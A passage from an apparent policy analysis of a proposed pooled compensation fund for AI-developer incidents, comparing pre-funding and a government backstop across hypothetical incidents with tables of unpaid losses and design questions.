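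Developers' words and actions also suggest that money for accidents isn't the main influence on their speed. Friedman quotes Elon Musk as saying he had held back on AI until he decided it would happen with or without him, and "now it's pedal to the metal." Trout doubts that a cash reserve of $20 billion, or even $80 billion, would change how Musk or Sam Altman behaves. As Mowshowitz reads its prospectus, Anthropic refuses to slow down alone and claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't get AI to improve itself.

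Yet a month later, Anthropic had delayed training its next model and was asking for mandatory checks on AI, according to *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026). Developers can evidently slow down without an incident fund, and mandatory checks would address their fear of losing ground to rivals more directly than compensating victims would.

### Full pre-funding

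Suppose the members pay the whole $20 billion in advance, so that no call can fail. Each has to find another $2.5 billion. If that money comes out of the $10 billion that victims could have reached anyway, Incident B still leaves an $8 billion shortfall, because the pool has $20 billion instead of $10 billion but the four failed developers have $30 billion between them instead of $40 billion.

Pre-funding pays victims more only if it adds money they couldn't otherwise have collected, for example by making developers raise new capital or set aside cash they would have spent. With $15 billion of new money, the pool covers all of Incident B and has $2 billion left, but the result for Incident C hardly changes.

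Paying in advance might still make members watch each other more closely. Trout notes that from 1975 US nuclear operators had to share the cost of major accidents, but only through calls made after an accident. They didn't create a mutual or an effective body to police themselves until after Three Mile Island, when they also began paying premiums in advance. The accident and the new premiums came too close together to tell which mattered more.

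### A public backstop

Now suppose the government promises to pay up to $100 billion once the original pool is empty. The table compares the losses left unpaid under each version.

| | Incident A | Incident B | Incident C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original draft | $0 | $8 billion | $972 billion |
| Full pre-funding from assets victims could already reach | $0 | $8 billion | $972 billion |
| Full pre-funding with new money | $0 | $0 | $969.5 billion |
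| Original draft with a $100 billion backstop | $0 | $0 | $872 billion |

The backstop removes victims' reason to rush to claim in Incident B. The government could lend the missing $8 billion and recover it from the two surviving developers over 20 years, at $200 million a year each before interest. That would give them another reason to leave, so they would have to remain liable for the debt if they did. Insurers would still face claims from the developers' customers unless the backstop covered those too.

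For Incident C, a loan that covered everything would cost each of the five surviving developers $9.7 billion a year, more than the $7.5 billion each has left. Taxpayers would have to bear most of the cost. Neither version of the backstop changes what the responsible developer loses, so neither gives it a new reason to delay a release.

### Questions for a real proposal

| Question | Answer for the original draft |
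|---|---|
| Who would rush without the fund, and does it pay for the loss they fear? | It helps victims, but does little for insurers and nothing for developers afraid of losing to rivals |
| What triggers payment, and how soon does money arrive? | The test assumes no disputes or delay, which is unrealistic |
| What is the largest incident at one developer that it can fully cover? | $28 billion |
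| How much of the pool is available if most members fail together? | $10 billion of $20 billion in Incident B |
| Does the prepaid money add to what victims could already reach? | The test assumes so for the first $5 billion |
| If money runs short, does claiming early pay? | No, because victims share equally |
| Can members escape a bill by leaving? | The draft has no rule against it |
| Who pays for the next incident, and who pays above the limit? | Nobody has promised to |
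| How much would a developer save by delaying a dangerous release? | $50 million in the example, the same as without the fund |
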